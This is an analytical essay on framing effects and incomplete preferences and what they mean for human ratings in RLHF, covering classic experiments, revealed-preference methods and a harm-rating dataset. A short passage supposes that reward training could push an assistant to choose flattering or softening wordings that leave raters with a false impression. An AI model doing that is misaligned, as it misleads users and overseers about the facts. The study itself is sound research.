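Kühberger observed in 1995 that the sure programme's description mentions the 200 people who will be saved but not the other 400, whereas the gamble's description covers everyone. When he gave participants a full description ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), the framing effect disappeared. Mandel argued in 2014 that people understand the sure programme as saving at least 200. If so, it may save more people than the gamble does on average. In the version that describes deaths, people would understand that at least 400 will die, so the sure programme may save fewer.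 Choosing it in the first version and rejecting it in the second would then be consistent.

According to Geurts (2011), if two sentences are synonymous, swapping them inside a longer sentence should not change its meaning. But "It's good that 200 people will be saved" is very different from "It's good that 400 people will die". *Meaning and framing* (Fisher, 2020) uses attribute framing to examine the related question of where a sentence's meaning ends and what listeners infer from its use begins.

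McKenzie and colleagues are not persuaded by these arguments, although they would help their case against strict invariance. They think the "at least" reading is implausible for gambles over money, which produce similar effects. They also doubt that a difference in meaning matters unless it gives the listener different relevant information. Kühberger's result also has another possible explanation. A full description puts the gain next to the loss, which could remove a framing effect even if everyone had understood the original version correctly.

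Information leakage might still justify the shift in the disease problem, but McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has established this. Defenders of the shift would have to show that speakers have reasons for choosing "saved" or "die" and that those reasons justify how listeners respond. Each version of the disease problem describes both programmes in the same terms, so they would have to explain why a speaker's choice to describe both in lives saved gives the listener a reason to prefer the sure one.

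Sher and McKenzie offer some preliminary evidence that a speaker's wording can reveal a preference here too. Participants read full descriptions of both programmes, said which they preferred, and then described the programmes to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. However, whichever programme they preferred, participants tended to describe the gamble as a chance that 600 people would be saved and a chance that 600 would die, rather than in the wholly positive or wholly negative terms used in the disease problem.

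The employment study also described both programmes in the same terms. A listener might infer from "90% employed" and "95% employed" that both programmes do well by the country's usual standard, but that is no reason to switch between them. Leakage more easily justifies a change in how someone rates a single programme than the reversal that Quattrone and Tversky found. For the disease problem, McKenzie and colleagues appeal instead to incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked.

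### When an assistant's wording is evidence

When an assistant's answer says that a treatment has an 85% survival rate, a rater may infer, perhaps without noticing, that this rate is high. If a doctor had written the answer, that inference would often be right. With an assistant, it is sound only if the assistant tends to give the survival rate, rather than the death rate, when survival is unusually high.

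An assistant may well choose its words as human speakers do, because it learned from text they wrote. Later training could also weaken the pattern, for example by making the assistant more encouraging. The experiments on speakers described above all tested people, so we can't assume their results apply to assistants. Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing Effects* that a reader can usually check logical equivalence by inspection, while information equivalence requires a study of how speakers in a particular setting choose their words. A researcher could run such a study on an assistant by giving it the same employment figure alongside different usual levels and counting how often it used each wording. The result might differ between assistants, or between versions of the same one.

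The table extends the earlier example to three assistants, again with invented numbers. In each case, the rater initially thinks 90% is equally likely to be above or below the usual level.

| How the assistant chooses its wording | Says "90% employed" if the figure is above usual | Says "90% employed" if it is below usual | Chance that it is above usual after "90% employed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the speaker in the example | 80% | 50% | 62% |
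| Prefers the positive figure regardless | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Uses the positive figure to soften bad news | 50% | 80% | 38% |

A rater used to human speakers might infer a 62% chance for all three assistants. She would be right about the first, be overconfident about the second, and adjust her estimate in the wrong direction for the third.

Wording in other parts of the rating task carries different information. A user who asks about 10% unemployment rather than 90% employment may be worried about people who lose their jobs, and a reply can reasonably address that worry. But the user's choice of words is not evidence about the city's economy, so it gives the rater little reason to reward different economic claims. If the developer's briefing uses unemployment figures, raters may take this as a hint about what the developer wants, even if the person who wrote the briefing gave the choice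 no thought.

A rater's task also differs from that of a patient listening to a doctor. The patient uses the doctor's wording to fill a gap in his own knowledge, while the rater is supposed to check what the wording suggests. If an answer's wording convinces her that 90% is high, and she rates the answer well for reporting good news, she has skipped that check. She can make it if she knows the usual level. If employment is normally 85%, she should favour "90% employed", which correctly suggests that employment is high. If it is normally 97%, she should favour "10% unemployed", which correctly suggests that employment is low.

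This helps to settle what belongs in q, the part of the reward that reflects an answer's content. Wording that leaves the user with a true impression makes an answer more useful, so its effect on the rating belongs in q. A preference for positively worded figures that is the same whether the figure is high or low does not belong in q, because it can't depend on what the wording suggests about the facts. A developer who looked only at the average shift in ratings across many topics could not tell these two effects apart.

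Training can also destroy the regularity that made a rater's response reasonable. Suppose an assistant starts out like the first one in the table, and raters who don't know the usual level score its answers higher when it gives the employment figure. Unless the reward model can detect when the figure is unusually low, it will reward "90% employed" in both circumstances, and training will make the assistant more likely to use that wording in both. As the assistant becomes more like the second one in the table, raters can infer less about the usual level from its choice of the positive figure, so they have less reason to score that wording higher.

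## The case that some raters have no settled preference to keep constant

A person can care about both jobs and prices without having decided how much inflation she would accept to keep another 5% of the workforce employed. If her values don't rank the two employment programmes, she can choose A after one wording and B after the other without picking a worse programme either time. The strict argument excludes this possibility by assuming completeness, the axiom of expected utility theory that, for any two options, a person prefers the first, prefers the second, or is exactly indifferent between them. Someone whose values leave some pairs unranked has incomplete preferences.

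McKenzie and colleagues see no good reason to make completeness a requirement of rationality. Completeness implies, for example, that everyone has an exact price for every hat, preferring the hat to any smaller sum and any larger sum to the hat. They know of no evidence that people have such prices, and they argue that a theory of rational choice can't determine how precise anyone's values must be.

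If a person's preferences are complete, a researcher can infer a mistake from a switch alone. Otherwise, the researcher has to know something about the person's values before calling either choice wrong.

### Indifference and the absence of a ranking

Indifference is an exact tie, so any improvement to either option breaks it. If a voter is indifferent between the two programmes, cutting inflation under A from 12% to 11.9% should make her prefer A. If she still has no preference after the cut, her values did not rank the programmes as equal but left them unranked, and a small improvement to one may not change that.

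Exact ties are rare, but the two options in the disease problem are tied for anyone who cares only about the average number of survivors. Even under the strict argument, such a person makes no mistake by switching. For everyone else, the defence of switching depends on their having no ranking of the two options, not even as equals.

Rating forms usually can't record a missing ranking. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with an eight-point scale, used for early versions of the assistant Claude, that forces raters to favour one answer. A rater with no ranking has to report a tie on the first and invent a preference on the second. To tell her apart from an indifferent rater, a developer could correct a small error in one answer and ask again. An indifferent rater should now prefer the corrected answer, while a rater with no ranking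 may still have none.

Lambert lists completeness among the axioms that developers rely on when they reduce preferences to a single reward, and argues that essentially none of them hold in RLHF. A reward model gives each output a number, so it can represent a tie between two outputs but not the lack of any ranking between them.

Suppose raters split evenly between answers A and B, and also between B and A+, a version of A with a small error corrected, but 90% prefer A+ to A. No set of rewards can match all three results. If raters compared each pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards place A+ about 0.58 above B, and B about 0.58 above A. Under those rewards, 64% would choose A+ over B, when only half did, and 76% would choose A+ over A, when 90% did. However, a group divided between firm supporters of A and firm supporters of B could produce the same data, so pooled choices alone can't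 show that anyone's preferences are incomplete.

### An example with two attributes

McKenzie and colleagues illustrate incomplete preferences with options that have scores on two attributes. Suppose the attributes are an answer's accuracy and its clarity, so (5, 5) scores 5 on each. A rater thinks that a point of accuracy is worth between two and three points of clarity, but has no more exact figure in mind. With w as the weight on accuracy, an answer's value is:

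value = w × accuracy + clarity, where w is between 2 and 3

The answer (5, 5) is better than (4, 6) for this rater because it gains a point of accuracy, which is worth at least 2 points of clarity to her, and loses only one point of clarity. If the second answer is (4, 7.5), then (5, 5) gains the same point of accuracy but loses 2.5 points of clarity, and her values don't determine which answer is better. The table gives two more comparisons.

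| Answer compared with (5, 5) | Lead of (5, 5) if w = 2 | Lead of (5, 5) if w = 3 | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6) | 1 | 2 | (5, 5) is better |
| (4, 7.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| (4, 7.6) | −0.6 | 0.4 | None |
| (4, 8.5) | −1.5 | −0.5 | (4, 8.5) is better |

If she were indifferent, raising the second answer's clarity from 7.5 to 7.6 would make her prefer it, but she still has no ranking. If one wording leads her to treat accuracy as worth 2.8 points of clarity and another leads her to treat it as worth 2.2, she will choose (5, 5) over (4, 7.5) under the first wording and the reverse under the second. Both weights are within her range, so neither choice conflicts with her values. But if a wording leads her to choose (4, 6) over (5, 5), she has made a mistake, because no weight in her range supports that choice.

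The same reasoning applies when a rater scores a single answer. If her standards place it somewhere between 60 and 70 out of 100, she can give it 62 under one wording and 68 under another without error, but a score of 85 would be an error.

### Imprecise values and conflicting values

The rater in the example has imprecise values. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, distinguish this from value conflict, in which a person accepts two ways of judging her options but has no principle for deciding between them when they conflict. Their example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between his duties as a son, which favoured staying with his mother, and his duties as a citizen, which favoured leaving to fight the Nazis.

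A person with imprecise values may have to choose arbitrarily. Sher and McKenzie consider framing effects in a single choice of this kind neither good nor bad, provided she never takes an option that her values rank below another. If her values conflict instead, she accepts reasons on each side, and further reflection may resolve the conflict. A rater who wavers over whether a reply to a grieving user should be blunt or comforting may have such a conflict. A finer scale won't help her, but asking her to rate honesty and kindness separately would at least record what she thinks of each.

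A rater may also be unsure because she can't tell which answer her values favour. McKenzie and colleagues call this epistemic incompleteness. Suppose she cares only about accuracy and has to compare two long answers about tax law. One is more accurate, so her values rank them, but she lacks the time or knowledge to find out which. If the wording sways her choice, she may pick the answer that is worse by her own standard. She needs a reference book or more time, and a developer who treated her choice as a matter of taste would be training the assistant on a guess.

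### Bermúdez's case for seeing a problem in several ways

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Frame It Again* (2020) and *Rational Framing Effects* (2022) that describing a problem in several ways can be part of choosing rationally.

One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis or abandon his fleet's expedition to Troy. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people. He also prefers failing them to murdering his daughter, although he knows that following Artemis's will means murdering her. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. They would form a cycle if Agamemnon treated the two descriptions of the sacrifice as interchangeable, but each description draws attention to something that matters. Someone who saw only an act of obedience, or only a murder, would understand the choice less well than someone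 who saw both. Bermúdez thinks a rational person should be able to move between these perspectives and compare the reasons each brings out.

Sher and McKenzie agree that framing effects need not be irrational, but they think incomplete preferences provide a firmer basis for saying so. They distinguish the words someone reads, which experiments change, from how she then thinks about the problem, which is the subject of Bermúdez's argument. "Murder" and "obedience" clearly bring different values to mind, but "90% employed" and "10% unemployed" much less obviously do. McKenzie and colleagues also point out that Bermúdez does not use his theory to explain simple risky-choice framing.

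Sher and McKenzie also point out that nobody has a theory of how to reconcile conflicting values rationally. Agamemnon may be sensible to consider both descriptions, but doing so doesn't determine what he should do or which ways of deciding would be unreasonable. Standard models of choice can't help, because they start from preferences that already resolve the conflict.

In *Frames and rationality* (2022), Bermúdez replied to commentaries on his article, some of which objected to his whole approach. One objection is that finding good reasons within a frame doesn't make it rational to have adopted that frame, especially since circumstances often limit which frames people can choose. Another is that a person may reason well from a reference point she adopted through bias.

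Both objections matter for raters, who usually see one wording that someone else chose. A rater who reads only the unemployment briefing hasn't compared perspectives, so her choice can't show the flexibility that Bermúdez admires. His argument supports showing her both briefings more than it supports trusting her answer after reading one.

### How people construct an answer

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people often form preferences while answering, instead of recalling ones they already hold. Much of his evidence comes from choices between a bet with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people choose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the riskier one. One explanation is that naming a price in dollars makes people pay more attention to the size of the prize. If so, each way of asking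 helps to produce the preference it seems to measure. Developers also have to choose between ways of asking when they decide whether raters should compare two answers or score each one separately.

A constructed preference is different from an incomplete one. Slovic's account describes how people arrive at an answer, whereas completeness concerns whether their values determine one. Someone who has never multiplied 17 by 24 has to work out the product, but 408 is still the only right answer. Likewise, the rater in the example may never have compared (5, 5) with (4, 6), but her values favour (5, 5), so she is wrong if a wording leads her to choose (4, 6). A person can also give the same answer every time from habit when her values don't rank the options. Evidence that a rater constructed her answer therefore doesn't excuse a mistake, but it does give a developer reason to ask again in another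 way.

### What a developer can learn from raters who switch

Two methods from economics recover information from choices that depend on framing. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel treat x as unambiguously chosen over y if a person never chooses y when x is available, however the choice is framed. If her choices change with the frame, their method leaves x and y unranked. It also allows an analyst to discard a choice for an independent reason, such as evidence that the person misunderstood the facts.

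In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020), Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck estimate what share of a group prefers each option. They assume that people who choose the same option under both frames prefer it, and that framing doesn't change what anyone prefers. When someone's choice changes with the frame, it doesn't directly reveal their preference, so the analyst needs a further assumption to infer it.

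Suppose ten raters compare an answer that recommends programme A with one that recommends B. They do this twice, once after a briefing worded in terms of unemployment and once after a briefing worded in terms of employment.

| Raters | After the unemployment briefing | After the employment briefing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | B | B |
| 2 | A | A |
| 3 | B | A |

Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, five raters rank B above A, two rank A above B, and the other three have no usable ranking. The rule keeps the developer from reading too much into a choice, but it may discard a real preference that one briefing obscured. Testing more wordings can reduce the number of usable rankings but cannot increase it.

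With Goldin and Reck's method, five of the seven consistent raters (71%) prefer B. To apply that figure to all ten, the developer must assume that consistency is unrelated to preference, at least among raters who are alike in the characteristics she has measured. That assumption may well be false here, since people with strong views about unemployment could be both more consistent and more likely to choose B. Without it, if every rater has a preference, the share who prefer B could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, depending on what the three who switched prefer.

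The size of B's reward lead depends on which choices the developer counts. If she pools all 20, 65% favour B, which gives it a lead of about 0.62. Using only the consistent raters raises the lead to 0.92. If she had used only the unemployment briefing, B would have received 80% of the choices and a lead of 1.39, and she would not have known that three of the ten raters changed their choice with the wording.

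Developers often can't ask everyone twice. Goldin and Reck's method also works when each person sees one randomly assigned wording, provided the wording never pushes anyone in the opposite direction from the rest. Let h be the share who choose B under the wording that favours it, and l the share who choose B under the other wording. Then:

share of consistent people who prefer B = l / (l + 1 − h)

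For the ten raters, this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 71% again. For Quattrone and Tversky's results, it gives 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.36), or 56%, so a small majority of the consistent participants would prefer B. In the rerun by Kuehnhanss and colleagues, 53% and 44% chose B under the two wordings, and the estimate falls to 48%. The programme that most consistent participants would prefer therefore differs between the two studies, but both estimates are close to 50% and come from small samples.

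The estimate can be wrong if some people switch the other way. Suppose that four raters always chose B, one always chose A, four switched from B to A, and one switched from A to B. B would still receive eight choices after the unemployment briefing and five after the employment briefing, so the formula would still give 71%. But four of the five consistent raters, or 80%, chose B. The difference between men and women in the rerun by Kuehnhanss and colleagues suggests that this error could occur in practice.

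Neither method can show why a rater switched answers. She might have no ranking of the two, might have made a mistake, or might have changed her answer even if the wording had stayed the same. Goldin and Reck's extension to people who switch works only if those people have preferences to infer. If a rater's values leave the two answers unranked, she has no preference for a better estimate to reveal.

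A rater whose choice on one pair changes with the wording can still give useful information on other pairs. Suppose the rater who weighs accuracy against clarity chooses (5, 5) over (4, 6) under both wordings, and (4, 8.5) over (5, 5) under both. The developer can infer that a point of accuracy is worth between 1 and 3.5 points of clarity to her, even if her choice between (5, 5) and (4, 7.5) changes every time the wording does.

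### Where the defence stops

Incomplete preferences can't excuse every framing effect. In the merged version of Tversky and Kahneman's marble problem, most participants chose a lottery that was worse by any standard that favours more money. A person's values can leave two options unranked only if each option has some advantage, and the chosen lottery had none. McKenzie and colleagues accept that the dominance rule, which forbids such choices, holds even for people with incomplete preferences. They argue that incomplete preferences are common but don't measure how common. When people change their choice because the wording changes, that is weak evidence of incomplete preferences, since mistakes can have the same effect.

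Two permissible choices can also lead to a bad result together. The rater in the example can choose (4, 7.5) over (5, 5), because her values don't rank them. Her values don't rank (4, 7.5) against (4.9, 5) either, so she can then choose (4.9, 5). After two permissible choices, she has moved from (5, 5) to an answer that is less accurate and no clearer.

McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent choices can combine to produce a bad result, but they doubt that this often happens outside the laboratory. People may protect themselves by sticking with an arbitrary choice when they face related ones. A shopper who has decided that a hat is worth $15 can use that figure the next time she sees one. This protection is weaker in RLHF, where different people may rate related answers without seeing each other's choices.

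Suppose every rater shares the values in the example, and the wording of each task leads 60% to choose (4, 7.5) over (5, 5) and 60% to choose (4.9, 5) over (4, 7.5). Nobody compares (4.9, 5) with (5, 5) directly. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices alone gives the winning answer in each pair a reward about 0.41 higher than the other. It therefore places (4.9, 5) about 0.81 above (5, 5) and predicts that 69% of raters would prefer it, although every one of them would reject it in a direct comparison. The raters made no error, and the prediction is wrong because the fit treats choices that their values merely allowed as evidence of what they valued more.

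## Whether people stand by their different answers when they see both wordings

One way to find out whether a change of answer was a mistake is to show the person both wordings with her answers and ask whether she wants to change either answer. She should want to if she broke a rule she accepts, but she may see nothing to correct if she drew a sensible inference from the wording or if her values don't rank the options.

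Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that people who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently were usually puzzled by this. After rereading both versions, they still wanted to avoid risk in the "lives saved" version and to gamble in the "lives lost" version. They also wanted to be consistent, but no pair of answers could satisfy all three wishes. Kahneman made a similar claim in his Nobel Prize biography in 2002. If he was right, people who show framing effects are wrong by their own standard, which is all the lenient version of invariance requires. But McKenzie and colleagues point out that Kahneman and Tversky offered only anecdotes, and never reported how many people they had questioned or how many of those people wished to be consistent.

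### Second thoughts about the disease problem

Deborah Frisch measured this in two experiments in 1993, which McKenzie and colleagues recount. Among participants who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently, 69% in one experiment and 47% in the other said afterwards that both versions should be treated the same. The reaction Kahneman and Tversky described was therefore common, but the remaining 31% and 53% did not regard their different answers as an error.

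Perhaps those people had not understood the case for invariance. Slovic and Tversky suggested in 1974 that if a rule is rational, people who understand it better should be more willing to accept it. McKenzie and colleagues tested this in three experiments. They summarized the results in 2025, while the full paper was still in preparation, but did not include the numbers of participants, so it is hard to tell how precise the results are.

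In the experiment on the disease problem, participants read one version after the other and made a choice each time. In the version about lives saved, 71% chose the sure programme, compared with 55% in the version about deaths. About 20% of participants chose it only in the version about lives saved. The researchers then put the two versions side by side, explained that only the wording differed, and asked how reasonable it was to answer them differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.4, slightly on the reasonable side. It was 1.3 among the participants who had chosen the sure programme only in the version about lives saved, and 0.1 among the others.

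Next, participants read an argument for invariance and an argument against it. The second was that a person could reasonably aim either to guarantee that some people survive or to keep open the chance that everyone does, and that each wording might bring a different aim to mind. The ratings hardly changed. McKenzie and colleagues reported results only for the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments, so careless reading probably wasn't the reason. But everyone read both arguments, so their effects may have cancelled out.

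It is also unclear whom the average of 1.3 represents. The gap between the two versions was 16 points, about a third of the gap in Tversky and Kahneman's original study, where each person saw only one. Some of McKenzie and colleagues' participants probably recognized the problem the second time and repeated their answer. People who believe in consistency are the most likely to do that, so the group that still showed the effect would overrepresent people who see nothing wrong with answering differently. Someone in an ordinary framing experiment, who has seen only one wording, might react quite differently to the other. People may also defend an answer simply because they have just given it.

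### Lean beef and a doctor's advice

In another of the experiments, participants rated the same ground beef twice, once described as "85% lean" and once as "15% fat". Their ratings differed in 45% of cases. Some of these differences were probably retest noise, the variation in a person's scores when they rate the identical item twice. The summary mentions no control group that read the same wording both times.

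When participants saw the two descriptions together, 15% of them changed a rating, and most of these made their two ratings match. At least two thirds of the 45% who had rated the beef differently therefore kept their ratings. Participants also rated how reasonable it was to judge the beef differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. The average was 6.4 among those who had done so and 3.3 among those who hadn't. After everyone had read arguments on both sides, only 2% changed their ratings of the beef. The averages for reasonableness rose to 6.6 and 4.4, so the arguments moved people slightly away from invariance.

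The task suited the view that wording carries information. Participants rated how lean the beef was compared with other beef on the market, and a speaker's choice between "lean" and "fat" can reveal that. In *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, Sahn, Stoker and Lerman object that the two inferences can't both be true, because the same beef can't be both leaner and fattier than usual. They argue that the effect still violates invariance, even if each inference is sensible.

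This objection is weak against someone who has heard only one description, since she can use only the evidence she has. It is stronger once she knows that both descriptions refer to the same beef, because she can then combine whatever they suggest into one estimate. Even when they knew this, at least 30% of participants kept two different ratings. Either they failed to combine the evidence, or they thought they were being asked what they would think after hearing each description alone.

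In the remaining experiment, participants considered someone else's decision. A patient was considering a new treatment, and her doctor could tell her either that it cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. A pie chart showed that the two statements were equivalent. Some participants then read an argument for invariance, others read that speakers tend to use negative terms for outcomes they consider relatively bad, and the rest read both arguments or neither. Just over half of all participants said it would be in the patient's interest to let the doctor's wording influence her, and the arguments made no significant difference.

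Some groups here read only one argument, so the arguments can't simply have cancelled each other out. However, a doctor usually knows how a treatment compares with the alternatives, so a listener has more reason to attend to a doctor's wording than to most other speakers'. The participants who approved of following a doctor's wording might not approve of following the wording of a speaker who knew less.

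### People who do correct themselves

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, found people much more willing to revise. They showed 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, six rules of rational choice. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose between lotteries for them or to choose for themselves. Participants accepted the rules about 85% of the time, but accepted reversed versions only about 10% of the time. One reversed rule said that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A.

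Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had picked because people in earlier studies often broke the rules in such cases. Whenever a participant had broken a rule she had accepted, she saw the rule next to her choices. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict as it was. One decision, selected at random from all stages, determined each participant's payment.

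| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: always make the same choice between the same two lotteries | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(In the remaining cases, participants changed both the choices and the rule, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.)

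When participants resolved a conflict between their choices and one of the six rules, they usually changed their choices to follow the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the participants' own standards. Participants changed their choices to follow the rule in 47% of all conflicts, but this figure depends heavily on the mix of questions because one rule, dominance, produced so many of the conflicts. For the other five rules together, the figure was about 60%.

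Participants broke the rules they had accepted 30% of the time and the rules they had declined 24% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. A rater who agrees that wording shouldn't matter may therefore be as influenced by it as one who disagrees.

### Why the experiments disagree

The six rules don't include description invariance. The closest is consistency, which participants never simply dropped after breaking it. But consistency concerns a choice between the same two lotteries, and people can accept it without accepting that a reworded question is the same question. Frisch's participants disagreed about this second point, and an experiment on consistency can't test it.

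The procedures also put different pressure on people. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's method, in which people endorse a rule before they see themselves break it, with Humphrey and Kruse's, which confronts people directly. McKenzie and colleagues didn't ask for an endorsement first either. People who have just told a researcher that they want to follow a rule may change their choices to avoid contradicting themselves, whatever they think of the rule. The reversed rules give some idea of how often this happens, because hardly anyone could have had a good reason to follow one. Participants still changed their choices to fit a reversed rule in 20% of conflicts.

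Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment raises more doubt. They tested 500 people on the independence axiom, the rule that mixing the same third lottery into two options shouldn't change which one a person prefers. When participants' choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time, whether that rule was the axiom or its opposite. Far more people had accepted the axiom (75% against 25%), but the revisions alone provide no evidence that it was the better rule.

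More reflective people were less likely to change their choices to fit the independence axiom. Among those with above-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the axiom, compared with 36% and 17% of those with below-average scores. This is contrary to Slovic and Tversky's suggestion that better understanding should lead to greater acceptance of the axiom.

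The dominance results are a problem for the view that people who leave conflicts unresolved stand by their answers. Participants accepted dominance more often than any other rule, and nobody who wants more money has a reason to break it. Yet they left 49% of their conflicts with it unresolved, even after an explanation, and dropped the rule in another 21%. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that people may find it hard to see why their choices break rules that involve combining probabilities. They also found signs of fatigue. In a version of the experiment that charged participants $1 for making their own choices and gave them more conflicts to review, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Someone who leaves two conflicting answers in place may therefore be tired or confused, so leaving them doesn't show that she stands by them.

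The differences in design explain much of the disagreement, and the results are closer than they first appear. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did not change their choices to fit the rule in half of all conflicts, while in one of Frisch's experiments more than two thirds of the people who showed the effect thought they should have been consistent. A direct comparison would test description invariance with Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure. Participants would decide whether a rule should copy their answer from one wording to the other, and then see any reversals they had made.

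### When the effect shrinks

In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues gave the disease problem to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a wording effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original size. When choices are fairly evenly split, this is a gap of 25 to 30 percentage points between the two versions.

The effect can shrink much further when people hear from more than one source. Druckman found in *Using Credible Advice to Overcome Framing Effects* (2001) that advice from a trusted source reduced and sometimes removed the effect. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), he gave more than 550 participants problems including the employment question. Some read one wording and answered alone. Others also read the opposite wording, or discussed the problem with people who had read the same wording or a different one.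 Reading competing wordings and talking with others often eliminated the effect. Where it persisted, it could make people more confident in their answers, so a rater's confidence is weak evidence that the wording hasn't influenced her.

Druckman's participants saw the opposite wording before they answered, while participants in the studies by Frisch and by McKenzie and colleagues had already answered. This matters because people who haven't yet answered have no earlier answer to defend. But Druckman compared groups, so individual shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

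In a review of earlier work, Sahn and colleagues report that attribute framing tends to have smaller effects on people who have strong attitudes about the subject, prior knowledge of it or personal experience with it. The basketball fans, for example, were protected from the effect by their knowledge only when the subject was basketball. Effects also tend to grow as the two figures move apart, so a 75/25 split usually produces a larger effect than a 50/50 split. This pattern ends when the figure is so extreme that it points to the same answer under either wording.

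Their own experiment used a nationally representative sample of 3,510 American adults in January 2020. About half read a fact about a social problem worded either positively or negatively, for example that 80% of Americans live close enough to a hospital for adequate emergency care or that 20% live too far away. They then rated their anger, their worry, the seriousness of the problem and its priority for government, each from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher the ratings were after the negative wording. Overall concern is the average of the four ratings.

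| Problem | Overall concern | Anger | Government priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris in fish sold at market | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| High school graduation | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Distance from a hospital | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Safety of drinking water | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

The overall shift in concern was 31% of a standard deviation. It might have been different with other topics, since the researchers chose these examples using results from a pilot study. They included the fish example because it had shown a larger effect in the pilot, and the school and hospital examples as hard tests because they had shown the weakest effects. Without the fish example, the average shift is about 0.35. On the questions about government priority, only the fish example showed a clear effect.

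The other participants read about a policy as well as a problem. One group read that the policy would raise the share of people living close enough to a hospital from 80% to 90%, and another that it would cut the share living too far away from 20% to 10%. The wording did not significantly affect approval of the policy, willingness to support a petition or willingness to volunteer on any of the four issues.

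This is surprising if Quattrone and Tversky's explanation of the employment study is right, because halving the number of people without adequate access should then look like a greater improvement than raising the number with access by an eighth. However, Sahn and colleagues' participants judged a single policy, with a stated cost of $10 billion a year, rather than choosing between two. A difference in ratios may matter more when people weigh one policy's advantage directly against another's. The experiment still gives a developer reason not to assume that wording that makes raters angrier about a problem will also change which policy they support.

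### What raters are likely to do

If raters behave like the people in these experiments, seeing both wordings before they answer will often make their answers depend less on the wording. They will correct themselves less reliably if they see the second wording only after answering. If a developer presses them to be consistent, they may give matching scores without changing their minds.

A rater who stands by her different answers can still be wrong if the developer asked whether replies are accurate rather than which one suits the user better. In a study by Hilbig that Sahn and colleagues cite, people were much more likely to believe that police had failed to clear 30% of rape cases than that they had cleared 70%. The two statements are either both true or both false, so a rater who has seen both and still marks one as accurate and the other as inaccurate is wrong.

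## How far wording moves ratings of AI outputs

The experiments so far asked people about policies, medical treatments and food. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same effect in ratings collected for AI research. Much of their evidence comes from *PluriHarms*, a dataset for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to score 150 prompts for harm. Each rater imagined that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate answer to the prompt, then chose a number from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm).

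PluriHarms contains no deliberate rewordings, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a text-similarity program to find seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher judged that three pairs made the same request in different words and that the other four differed in harm. On those three pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases.

| Subject of the pair | Raters | Average for one wording | Average for the other | Scores within 15 points | Scores more than 30 points apart |
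|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a nuclear reactor unsafely | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 58% | 24% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 63% | 22% |
| Education of a bank's executives | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 89% | 5% |

(All 100 raters scored every prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain why two of the pairs have fewer.)

Large changes in individual scores were about as common on the security pair as on the reactor pair, but the average moved by 14.9 points on the reactor pair and only 1.1 points on the security pair. On the security pair, 20 of 90 raters changed their scores by more than 30 points, but the average barely moved because increases and decreases almost cancelled out.

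That average doesn't show how many raters moved. It would be the same if all 91 raters had moved by 15 points or if only the 22 with large swings on the reactor pair had moved, all in the same direction and by an average of 62 points.

### Separating wording from noise

Some of these differences were probably retest noise. Write d for the difference between one rater's scores for two wordings:

d = s + u + (e₁ − e₂)

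Here s is the average shift, u is how far her own reaction to the wording departs from that average, and e₁ and e₂ are the retest noise in her two scores. Over many raters, u and the noise average out to about zero. If the noise is equally large in both scores and unrelated to anything else, then:

average of d = s

variance of d = variance of u + 2 × variance of e

Retest noise therefore widens the spread of individual differences without creating an average shift. Li and colleagues also randomized the prompt order for each rater, so tiredness and drifting standards should have affected both wordings alike. Luck in recruiting raters probably doesn't explain the reactor result either. Even if individual differences on that pair had a standard deviation of 40 points, the average shift would have a standard error of only about 4. Raters almost certainly responded to something in the reactor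 prompts' text.

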